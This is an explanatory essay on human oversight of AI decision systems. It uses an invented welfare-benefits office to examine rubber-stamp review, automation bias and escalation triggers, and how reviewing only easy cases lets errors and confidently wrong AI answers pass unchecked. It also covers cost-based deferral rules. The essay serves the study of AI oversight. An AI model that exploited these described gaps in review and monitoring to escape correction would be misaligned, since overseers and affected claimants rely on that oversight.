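# Human oversight of AI and the hard cases: whether review means anything when it covers only the easy ones

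## What is human oversight of an AI system, and when is it called meaningful?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system's decisions and can evaluate, change or stop them. Public bodies and companies rely on it where a mistake could deprive someone of a benefit, a job or a correct diagnosis, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for the systems it classes as high-risk. The problem is older than today's AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to decades of earlier research in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that sufficiently reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give someone the job, train them for it and make room for it in its procedures. Under this definition, an employee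 who happens to notice a wrong letter before it is sent is not exercising oversight.

Suppose an office decides claims for a means-tested benefit, which is paid to people whose income and savings fall below set limits. An AI system reads the application form, payslips and bank statements, then returns either an amount to pay or a refusal. A caseworker who would have decided the claim from scratch a few years ago now works alongside the system. The office is invented, but real ones are moving in this direction. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes US states spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan food-stamp applications for mistakes before the money goes out. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps pick Universal Credit claims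 for review. The department stresses that its staff will make every decision on the selected claims. That is a real safeguard for those claims, but the software still has a good deal of influence because it helps determine which claims a person examines at all.

### Three arrangements

The caseworker can oversee the system in one of three ways. In the strictest, she must approve and sign every payment or refusal before it leaves the office. Engineers call this a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe her as a gate, because the process produces no decision without her contribution.

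Alternatively, the system sends out its decisions by itself while the caseworker watches and can step in. This is usually called "human on the loop", and Baum and Laux compare her to a switch. They observe that moving from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the human has a limited time to veto" changes the kind of causal role the person has, although a well-known scale of automation levels treats it as just another step. When a caseworker who acts as a gate is out sick, claims pile up until she returns, but when she acts as a switch, the system still sends them all out.

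In the third arrangement, the system settles most claims alone and she decides only the ones it sends her. Escalation means sending a case to a person for decision before the system's own answer takes effect. An escalation policy is the set of rules for which cases go to a person, to whom, with what information and by when. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on large language models, similarly describes escalation in terms of triggers, named parties and response times.

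Baum and Laux do not give escalation a category of its own, but their definitions can be applied to it claim by claim. The caseworker is a gate for the claims that reach her desk, but she is neither a gate nor a switch for the claims the system keeps, unless the office also gives her some way to watch them. The protection she provides therefore depends on which claims the system sends her.

Usage varies, and offices mix the arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a different third model, "over the loop", in which a person sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This model copes with large volumes but detects harm to individuals late. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the loop vocabulary for decision systems altogether, because suppliers and officials use "human in the loop" as a reassurance, much as companies use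 "green", without specifying what the human does or showing that it has any effect. The criticism is reasonable and applies to all three arrangements, since a claimant learns almost nothing from being told that a caseworker is involved.

### Rubber stamps and automation bias

Rubber-stamp review is approval of an AI system's output without an independent judgement of the case, as when a caseworker opens a claim, sees "refuse", and clicks to approve. *LAAF* calls this ceremonial review and contrasts it with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Substantive review is most likely to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much work or when the output reads fluently. According to Baum and Laux, a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgement, is part of the system rather than an overseer of it.

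Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Good performance encourages this bias, so laziness is seldom the whole explanation for careless review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) states that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system is reliable. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, this can become a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". A caseworker who has watched the system read three hundred payslips correctly has a decent reason to skim the next one. How many errors such reviewers miss is a separate empirical question.

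### Easy, ambiguous and contested claims

Not every claim puts the same strain on a reviewer. Suppose three arrive on one morning.

The first claimant has one employer, payslips that match the tax records and savings far below the limit. This is an easy case, meaning that the system's answer is very probably right and competent reviewers would agree on it.

The next is a market trader whose bank deposits come to more than the income he declared. The extra money might be undeclared takings, or it might be a loan from his brother. This is an ambiguous case, one in which the facts, the instructions or the rule leave the right answer unclear. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses nearly the same illustration, a welfare system faced with income records that conflict with declared income. (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU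 institutions handle personal data.)

The last claimant applied three weeks late because she was nursing her dying father, and the rules let the office accept a late claim for "good cause". Two experienced caseworkers agree on what happened, but one thinks the delay is plainly excusable and the other thinks she could have filled in the form after the first week. This is a contested case, meaning one where informed people disagree about the right answer even when they agree on the facts.

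Hard cases are ambiguous, contested, or both. The distinction matters in practice because another document may settle the trader's claim, but no document will settle the late claim. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, offers a philosophical explanation of why some choices cannot be settled this way. The reasons on each side can fail to show either that one option is better or that the two are equally good. In his example, an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and no calculation reveals a single best response.

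### What "meaningful" has been taken to mean

The EDPS defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight separately. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or symbolic gesture, and when that person has the power and position to monitor the system in substance. It is effective when the involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm and by promoting fairness. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, and the EDPS definitions overlap heavily. Under either definition, the caseworker's oversight fails if the office would have sent out the same letters without her, however conscientious she is.

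That standard is demanding, but it applies to the office's decisions as a whole. A caseworker who corrects a few errors in routine claims has improved the overall quality of those decisions. She would therefore meet a literal reading of the standard even if the office issued its decisions on the trader's claim and the late claim without her seeing them.

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They set out four conditions that a reviewer must meet to do this reliably.

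*Power to intervene.* The person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For the caseworker, this means an override that takes effect. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does nothing or an objection that management ignores by default, does not count. The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but their workloads were excessive, they had little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

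*Access to information* means that the overseer knows enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. She needs the claimant's documents as well as the system's verdict on them, some idea of where the system tends to go wrong, and enough time to use this information.

*Agency* means that the person can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. The caseworker needs protection from two kinds of threat to it. Sterz and colleagues, who call this condition self-control, have in mind threats such as exhaustion, or work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The EDPS, restating the condition as agency, puts more weight on pressure from above, since an operator who fears the consequences of an override may let a bad decision stand.

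The overseer must have *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do the job properly and weighs the interests of claimants and others with a stake in the result. Workplace incentives can undermine these intentions even when no one is malicious. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and its performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices issued. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review, although in theory they had the power and understanding to override them.

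Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions together are the conditions of moral responsibility, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that an office that gives its caseworker no time, or no access to the file, cannot fairly blame her for the refusal she signed.

A third account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a human present is not enough for control, since the human might only press a button whenever a light goes on. They set two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

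Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of the world. If the circumstances had differed in a way that matters, the result would have differed too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. A benefits system that refused claims because of the claimant's postcode could likewise be right most of the time and still fail to track. "System" here includes the operators and procedures as well as the software, so the caseworker can supply some of the responsiveness that the software lacks. She would have to notice that the claimant was late because she was nursing her father, and the office's procedures would have to let that fact change the decision. The moral reasons need not be the caseworker's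 own and may be those of the legislators who wrote "good cause" into the rules.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here because no one person meets both conditions. The same thing happens in the benefits office if the supplier knows that the software misreads self-employed income but the caseworker who signs the letters does not.

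### Which cases the reviewer must see

These accounts describe the reviewer's position well but give much less guidance on which cases she must see. Suppose the office gives its caseworker a working override, complete files, plenty of time and encouragement to disagree, but sends her only claims like the first one. She still meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for each claim she reviews.

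They could reply that effectiveness is relative to a risk, and that the overseer has neither knowledge of the trader's claim nor power over it, since she never sees it. This seems a fair reading of their definitions. But they deliberately leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given context, and they discuss choosing which outputs a person reviews only as an optional technical aid. Their example is a hiring tool that sets aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving fewer for the reviewer. Much then depends on how the tool identifies obviously fair evaluations. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer can intervene without being involved in every individual decision, so partial coverage is not a defect in itself, but their definition does not specify which decisions should be covered. Gaube and colleagues mention that a domain expert may review borderline cases, but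 only as one example of how an organisation might divide up the work.

Tracking comes closest to filling the gap, because a system that mishandles unusual claims is failing to respond to reasons that matter. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness only on a sufficient number of occasions, and the threshold depends on context. In an office where nearly all claims are easy, a system could meet a lax threshold while mishandling the hard ones. Kozlovski argues that work on their framework has also neglected cases in which reasons do not settle the answer. One of the three remedies he proposes for future research is to detect such cases and flag them for a person.

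Practical guidance goes somewhat further. The EDPS wants a welfare system to recognise claims with unclear circumstances and alert a human operator. It also recommends that offices reviewing only a sample of decisions examine high-risk and low-confidence ones more closely. This is design advice and not part of its definition of "meaningful". The EDPS also warns that systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), on software built around AI agents, states the principle that review must be available wherever human judgement materially affects the safety or usefulness of the outcome, while routine work proceeds without it. Applying this principle to welfare still requires someone to decide which claims are routine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running machine-learning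 systems in practice, lists several open questions, including when human intervention should begin, which cases should take priority and who should review them.

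## What is lost when people review only the easy cases?

Review improves an outcome only when the reviewer changes the system's answer, and a change can help only where that answer is wrong or where a person might reasonably decide differently. These cases tend to be the hard ones. If a benefits office sends its caseworker only straightforward claims, she will spend most of her day confirming answers that were already right, and her review will improve few outcomes.

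Errors cluster in the hard cases partly by definition, because an easy case is one in which the system's answer is very probably right. But the definition doesn't determine how unevenly errors are split between easy and hard cases in practice, or whether an office can tell easy claims from hard ones.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a year. Nine thousand are easy, and the system gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 90 errors. The other 1,000 are ambiguous, like the market trader's, and the system gets 30% of them wrong, which makes 300.

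Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 files. Such limits are normal. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, points out in the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that human overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules. In this example, the reviewers catch 80% of the errors in easy files, where a misread payslip is plain to anyone who checks the payslip, but only half of the errors in ambiguous files. For simplicity, assume they never overturn a right answer.

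| Files the reviewers read | Errors in those files | Errors caught | Errors that still go out | How often reviewers agree with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy files | 10 | 8 | 382 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 files drawn at random | 39 | about 22 | about 368 | 97.8% |
| 1,000 ambiguous files | 300 | 150 | 240 | 85% |

The same staff, working the same hours, are worse at spotting errors in ambiguous files than in easy ones, but they correct almost nineteen times as many claims when they review the ambiguous files.

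These rates are invented, but the ranking does not depend much on them. Multiplying the error rate by the catch rate gives 0.8 corrections per hundred easy files and 15 per hundred ambiguous ones. Reviewers would have to miss more than 97% of the errors in ambiguous files before reviewing easy files became the better use of their time.

The assumption that reviewers reach the right answers matters more. If they wrongly overturned a fifth of the 700 ambiguous claims that the system had decided correctly, they would add 140 errors and cancel nearly all of the gain. So the argument holds only if reviewers are better than the system at deciding these claims, and an office has to check whether they are.

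The example leaves out contested claims, such as the late application from the woman nursing her father, because nobody can count errors without an agreed right answer. When no one reads her file, she loses a person's decision on whether her reason for applying late was good enough.

### Where errors fall in practice

One real data set looks much like the invented one. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model classified each of 780 treatment changes by whether it began a new "line of therapy". Researchers count these lines to work out which patients are comparable. Clinicians had already classified the same changes, and the model's answer differed from theirs in 56 cases.

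The routine case was a switch to a different class of drug, and the model got three of the 488 switches wrong, or 0.6%. It got 19 of the 68 changes involving a transplant wrong, or 28%. The right answer for those depended on why the doctors had given the transplant, which was often missing from the records.

Oni and colleagues then simulated review to count how many patients clinicians would have to check before no more than 5% of the group still had an uncorrected mistake. Clinicians would have to check 82% of patients if they chose them at random, but 45% if they started with those whose treatment changes had the least support in earlier clinicians' decisions. There were only 56 errors, so the percentages would change if a few were distributed differently, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.6% and 28%.

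Questions with more than one defensible answer are also concentrated in the hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 language models and three human coders the same written rules for classifying texts from 14 political science studies. They compared each model with one coder at a time, and used the other two coders to tell clear texts from ambiguous ones. In the seven studies with the more reliable human coding, the models matched the remaining coder about 89% of the time where the other two agreed and 66% where they disagreed. They argue that much of this disagreement arises because the texts and rules allow more than one reading, so not all of it should be counted as machine error. A benefits office would still have reason to have a person review such cases, because the outcome depends on which defensible reading is chosen,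 and without review the system makes that choice.

### Agreement on easy files

An office that reviews only easy files can truthfully report that trained caseworkers agree with its system 99.2% of the time. That figure sounds like proof of quality, but it would be the same whether the system made no errors on the ambiguous claims, for a total of 90 errors a year before review, or got every one of them wrong, for a total of 1,090.

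A high agreement rate also doesn't show that anyone is reading the files. A caseworker who clicked "approve" on every easy file would agree with the system 100% of the time, while a careful colleague would disagree with it on eight files in a thousand. A manager who judged review by agreement would also choose the worse arrangement, because the one that corrects eight claims in a thousand scores 99.2% and the one that corrects 150 scores only 85%.

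Performance on easy cases can differ widely from performance on hard ones. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, people and language models chose between two posts containing slurs. When the two slurs were furthest apart in offensiveness, the models picked the same post as the person 84–97% of the time. When both posts used the same slur, agreement fell to 49–60%, close to chance. Someone who saw only the easy pairs could not have predicted this drop. Only one person judged each pair, so the drop does not show that the models chose wrongly.

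Leaving out difficult cases can also raise a system's score without improving the system. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, under eight set-ups. The default set-up matched the human coders' label on 69.6% of questions. Keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised this to 79.0% without changing any labels. The exclusions were uneven across topics, and half of the questions on public lands were dropped. A benefits office that measured quality only on undisputed claims could similarly leave out many self-employed claimants.

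Raw agreement is also inflated when one answer is much more common than the others. In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, fewer than 14% of texts belonged in the category of interest. In these studies, the human coders agreed more than 85% of the time but scored below 0.45 on a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, if nearly every easy claim is paid, two caseworkers can agree on most files by paying everyone.

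### False assurance and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that nominal oversight does harm rather than merely wasting time. He surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. The policies then legitimize flawed algorithms by giving officials and the public a false sense of security that comes from knowing a person is involved. An agreement rate of 99.2% could help get a system approved for purchase.

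Liability rules can give suppliers a reason to claim that a human plays a role in their systems, even a nominal one. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

Green's argument rests on doubts about what reviewers can do, and a defender of oversight might propose better training or more time. Neither helps an office that reads only easy files. Even a reviewer who caught every error in her thousand files would find only ten of the 390 errors, because the other 380 are in files she doesn't read.

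Green also argues that nominal oversight shifts blame from the agencies and vendors behind an algorithm to the frontline staff who work with it. He gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a mistaken face-recognition match. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had limited control over, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

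One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its built-in automatic braking was disabled, but attention moved quickly to the safety driver, who may have been watching a video.

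Elish does not claim that these operators were blameless, or that blame always falls on the nearest person. For example, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents, which show how the pattern works but not how common it is.

A caseworker at the benefits office who reviews 1,000 easy files and catches eight of the ten errors has signed two wrong letters. No reviewer signed the 300 wrong decisions on ambiguous claims, but the office can still mention its review team if a newspaper asks about them. The EDPS warns against using human involvement this way, to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

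### The case for reading easy files

Reviewers still can't safely ignore the easy cases. Some contain confident errors, which are wrong answers that the system rates as very probably right, so no confidence threshold sends them to a person. In the example, a team that caught every error in the ambiguous files would still let 90 wrong letters go out.

The real number could be much higher, because an office that sorts claims by the system's own confidence will put some hard claims in the easy pile. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models on spotting false or unsupported content. One GPT-6 model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of its decisions and was right on only 77% of those. With the catch rates in the example, easy files become as worthwhile to read as ambiguous ones once about 19% of them are wrong, and this model's confident decisions were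 past that point. (Its less confident decisions were worse still, with roughly half of them wrong, so a reviewer should have begun there.)

Models differ greatly in how often they are confidently wrong. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, Opus 5.5 in 0.4%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.1%. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) used legal cases, which are closer to benefit decisions. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least nine out of ten in 6.7% of cases, and Meta AI did so in 31.7%.

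The share of wrong answers that models give with high confidence also depends on how researchers score the answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories gave 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence, but that share fell to about half under a different scoring method.

Sorting by something other than stated confidence does not remove the problem. All eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, but on 191 of those the human coders chose a different one. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked translated passages by estimated risk, which pushed serious errors towards the top. Reviewing the riskiest fifth would still have caught only about 40% of those errors.

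In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested an inexpensive model for comparing and checking answers. It scored 99.8% on items that 13 other language models all got right. Some cases do seem to be truly easy, but an office cannot identify them just by asking its system how sure it is. People still need to review some of the cases the system is confident about, and how many depends on an error rate that the office can learn only by checking such cases.

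A simple case can also carry very high stakes. The system may be almost certain to be right when it stops a family's only income, while the trader's ambiguous claim might involve only a few pounds a week. The calculation therefore has to include the harm an error would do, as well as the error rate and the catch rate. In the example, an easy file is as worthwhile to read as an ambiguous one if a mistake in it would do about nineteen times as much harm. A wrongly stopped payment that causes someone to lose their home could easily do that much.

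Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, one of the policies Green discusses, already requires a human to make the final decision when the assessed impact is high enough. The research that *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviews also treats high-risk decisions and ambiguous readings of policy as separate grounds for human oversight. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor criterion for choosing which files to review, and the argument for reading hard files first holds only among claims with similar stakes. This does not support reading easy files indiscriminately, since most involve little doubt and no unusual harm.

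The number of errors may not capture what a claimant is owed. Someone who loses a state benefit might reasonably want a person to have considered the decision, even if that person would certainly have agreed with it. Legal scholars disagree about this. Reuben Binns connects human judgement with individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. Aziz Huq is sceptical of a general right to a human decision and thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better.

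If Binns is right, reviewing the 992 easy files on which the caseworker agreed was worthwhile, provided that she really considered them. But the office reads only 1,000 files out of 10,000, so a duty owed to every claimant would require ten times the staff, or perhaps a review for anyone who asks. Such a duty could not justify giving human attention to people with tidy payslips and withholding it from the trader. If anything, his claim to be heard is stronger, because what he says about his brother's loan might change the answer.

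The remaining reasons for reading easy files are practice and early warning. Elish cites research showing that skills atrophy when automation takes over, and her account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 illustrates the danger. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, monitoring more than flying, and they could not recover from a stall when the autopilot disconnected. Regularly reviewing ordinary claims can keep caseworkers familiar with the forms and with what a normal file looks like. But a caseworker who only approves finished answers may be gaining the same kind of experience as the pilots, who had many hours of mostly monitoring. She would get more practice from deciding some easy claims herself before seeing the system's answer.

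The case for early warning is stronger. The EDPS considers it a flawed assumption that an automated system will keep operating in the conditions its designers expected. A payroll company might change the layout of its payslips, or a supplier might update the model without changing its name. Yorke could not rule out such an update when comparing results from April and September, because the name used to call the model did not tie it to one version. Even with an unchanged set-up, five runs on a single day labelled 5.4% of the questions inconsistently.

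Suppose the new payslip layout raises the error rate on easy claims from 1% to 5%. The office now sends out 360 more wrong letters a year, more than all the errors in the ambiguous pile, and reviewers who read only ambiguous files will not notice. If they had set aside 200 of their 1,000 readings for randomly chosen easy files, they would have given up about 28 corrections a year, but they would have found about eight errors in the easy files instead of the usual one or two.

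## How are cases chosen for review, and can an AI system tell which are hard?

The benefits office in the last example started with its claims already sorted into easy and ambiguous ones. A real office has a single queue, so it needs triggers, which are conditions that send a case to a person. Five kinds of trigger are common, and each misses different hard cases.

### Five triggers and what they miss

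The simplest trigger for review is a fixed rule about the amount, the topic or whether anyone can undo the decision. The office might send a caseworker every repayment demand above £1,000, every claim that mentions a death and every decision that stops a payment. Designers of AI agents, systems that take actions as well as give answers, use similar rules. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a design in which an agent calls a separate component whenever a planned action meets predefined conditions, and that component determines whether a person must approve the action. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, needs the user's permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, according to its entry in the MIT AI Agent Index.

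Fixed rules work even if the system judges its own answers badly, and an auditor can check whether the office followed them. But they miss hard cases that have ordinary features. The market trader's claim may depend on a few pounds a week, so a rule about amounts would miss it. The late claim from the woman nursing her father reaches a caseworker only if whoever wrote the rules thought to include late claims. A rule about irreversible actions would require few reviews, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible. But it would miss most benefit decisions, because they can formally be reversed, even though a claimant who appeals against a refusal may lose her flat while she waits.

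Another option is to have the system attach a confidence score to each answer and escalate every claim that scores below a cut-off. This can catch the trader's mismatched deposits even if no rule mentions them. It misses wrong answers that score above the cut-off, and contested claims where the score is high. If the office has refused most late claims, a system trained on its records could assign 95% confidence to "refuse" as the expected answer. That prediction might well be right, even though two caseworkers would still disagree about the case.

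A second model can check the first. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes two ways to do this, both from research on when a cheap model should hand a case to an expensive one. In one, a separate scorer judges whether the cheap model's answer is adequate. In the other, several cheap models answer, and the case goes to the expensive model if they disagree. An office could send those cases to a person instead. These checks catch errors that one model makes alone, but not errors that the models share. Yorke's GPT-4o set-ups, for instance, sometimes all agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen. Models from different companies might share fewer errors, but two of them could still read "good cause" the same way where caseworkers disagree, and the models' agreement would not settle the question.

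Complaints draw on information that no model has, such as the trader's knowledge of whether his brother lent him the money. But a complaint arrives after the letter has gone out, so it can only correct a wrong decision that escalation might have prevented. Some claimants are too ill to complain or assume that the refusal must be correct, and people rarely complain about being overpaid. The EDPS adds that people may not know that an automated system decided their case.

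Random selection does not have this blind spot, because a claim's appearance does not affect its chance of being drawn. But an office that reads 2% of its claims at random will read only about 2% of the hard ones. A random sample is therefore better for estimating how many errors the other triggers miss than for catching those errors.

Each trigger misses different cases, so an office does better with several than with one. It could use fixed rules for high-stakes claims, a confidence cut-off for doubtful ones and a small random sample of the rest. Some hard claims would still go unreviewed, because a contested claim that looks ordinary, gets a confident answer and belongs to someone who never complains would reach a caseworker only if it fell in the random sample.

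### When is a review worth its cost?

A confidence trigger needs a cut-off, and a short calculation supplies one. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, w the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)w. If it escalates, the cost is c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

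c < (1 − p)w, which is the same as p < 1 − c/w.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the system's estimate of p is accurate. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

Suppose a review costs £20 and a wrong decision costs £80. For a claim with p = 70%, acting without review has an expected cost of £24, so the office should pay for the review. At p = 80%, the expected cost falls to £16 and the review is no longer worth paying for. If a wrong decision would cost £1,000, review is worthwhile whenever p is below 98%. The rule therefore accounts for stakes as well as doubt, but only if someone has estimated w, the cost of a wrong decision, for that kind of claim.

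The value of w also depends on whose losses the office includes. The office pays for the review, but the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so an office that considers only its own budget will set w too low and escalate too few claims.

Real reviewers make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the reviewer's decision is wrong. Escalation now costs c for the review plus an expected ew for the reviewer's errors. It is cheaper when

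c + ew < (1 − p)w, which is the same as p < 1 − e − c/w.

Shaikh derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one. With w = 4c, the threshold is 75% if the reviewer is never wrong, 65% if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and 45% if the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time. The relevant e is the reviewer's error rate on similar claims, because a caseworker who gets 2% of all files wrong may get a third of those from self-employed claimants wrong.

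Now take a reviewer who always agrees with the system. She is wrong exactly when the system is wrong, so e = 1 − p. Substituting this into the rule gives

p < 1 − (1 − p) − c/w, which is the same as p < p − c/w.

No value of p satisfies this, because a review always costs something. Escalating a claim to a reviewer who approves everything is never worthwhile, no matter how doubtful the claim is or how much an error would cost. The office sends the same wrong letters and also pays for the review.

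Most reviewers fall somewhere in between. Suppose a caseworker approves a share r of her files without reading them and decides the others correctly. Then e = r(1 − p), and escalation is worthwhile when p < 1 − c/((1 − r)w). Approving half the files unread has the same effect as doubling the cost of each review. With w = 4c, it lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%, and approving three quarters unread lowers it to zero. In the ten-thousand-claim example, where reviewers miss half the errors in ambiguous claims, reviewing such a claim is worthwhile only if an error costs at least about seven times as much as a review.

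A manager could misuse this result. Under the formula, an office should escalate fewer cases when its reviewers catch few errors, so it could cite its own careless review as a reason to automate more. But e and r are fixed in the formula, while an office can often lower both with more time, better training or fuller files.

How much a review holds up other work also depends on the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's limited attention. Each agent can search the records for a missing fact, ask the person or work on other parts of its task. They prove that no policy that treats each task separately is optimal, because every question can delay the answers to others. They also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the person can reply while it works. Their method, which estimates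 how much pairs of tasks delay each other, cut costs in simulations by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staffing is tight. This makes sense for restaurant bookings, but in a benefits office the same practice would make the trader's chance of having a person read his claim depend on how many caseworkers were off sick that week.

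The formula has a deeper problem with contested claims, because both p and e depend on there being a right answer. One way around this is to define p as the probability that a caseworker would agree with the system. That makes p measurable, but it replaces the question of whether nursing a dying father is good cause with a prediction of what staff would decide.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

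The simple version of the rule goes back to Chow, who in 1970 studied programs that may decline to classify an item. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, if an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a constant penalty c, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. This is the threshold above with w set to 1. Researchers call this approach the reject option, and it leaves out what happens to an item after the program declines it.

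Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the reject option's constant penalty for deferring a case with the actual losses of the person who then decides it. Those losses vary from case to case. They called this approach "learning to defer" and proved that it reduces to the reject option when the person does equally well on every case.

Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a form without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model should also hand over more cases of the illnesses that the doctor knows well, including some where its confidence is fairly high. Madras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients,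 a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

If the cost of review is ignored, Mozannar and Sontag's ideal rule is that the model should defer whenever its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. They also allow for an added cost of consulting the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the total cost of deferring as a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed fee, which has the same form as ew + c.

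Comparing the two confidences after training the model alone can still give poor results. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a simple model that can only separate cases with a straight line, and two groups of cases. No line can separate the first group well, but the expert finds it easy. A line works well for the second. A model trained on all the cases compromises between the groups and does badly on both. If the model and the deferral rule are trained together, the model can specialise in the second group and leave the first to the expert. Researchers have since extended the approach to several experts and to limits on their workloads, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) continues this work.

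To apply this, the benefits office needs records of what its caseworkers decide on each kind of claim and how often they are right. Mozannar and Sontag assume such records exist. An office that has sent its caseworkers only easy claims has no recent records for hard ones, so it cannot estimate e for the claims where it matters most.

### Confidence and confident errors

All these rules also need a value of p for each case, and the system usually has to supply it. One of the flawed assumptions about oversight that the EDPS lists is that systems will hand atypical cases to people. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to hand the case over. The EDPS's example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a service within Britain's National Health Service used to assess patients. A regulator's report in 2018 described cases in which the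 checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. The checker also suggested to a woman with a breast lump that she might be experiencing "hysteria".

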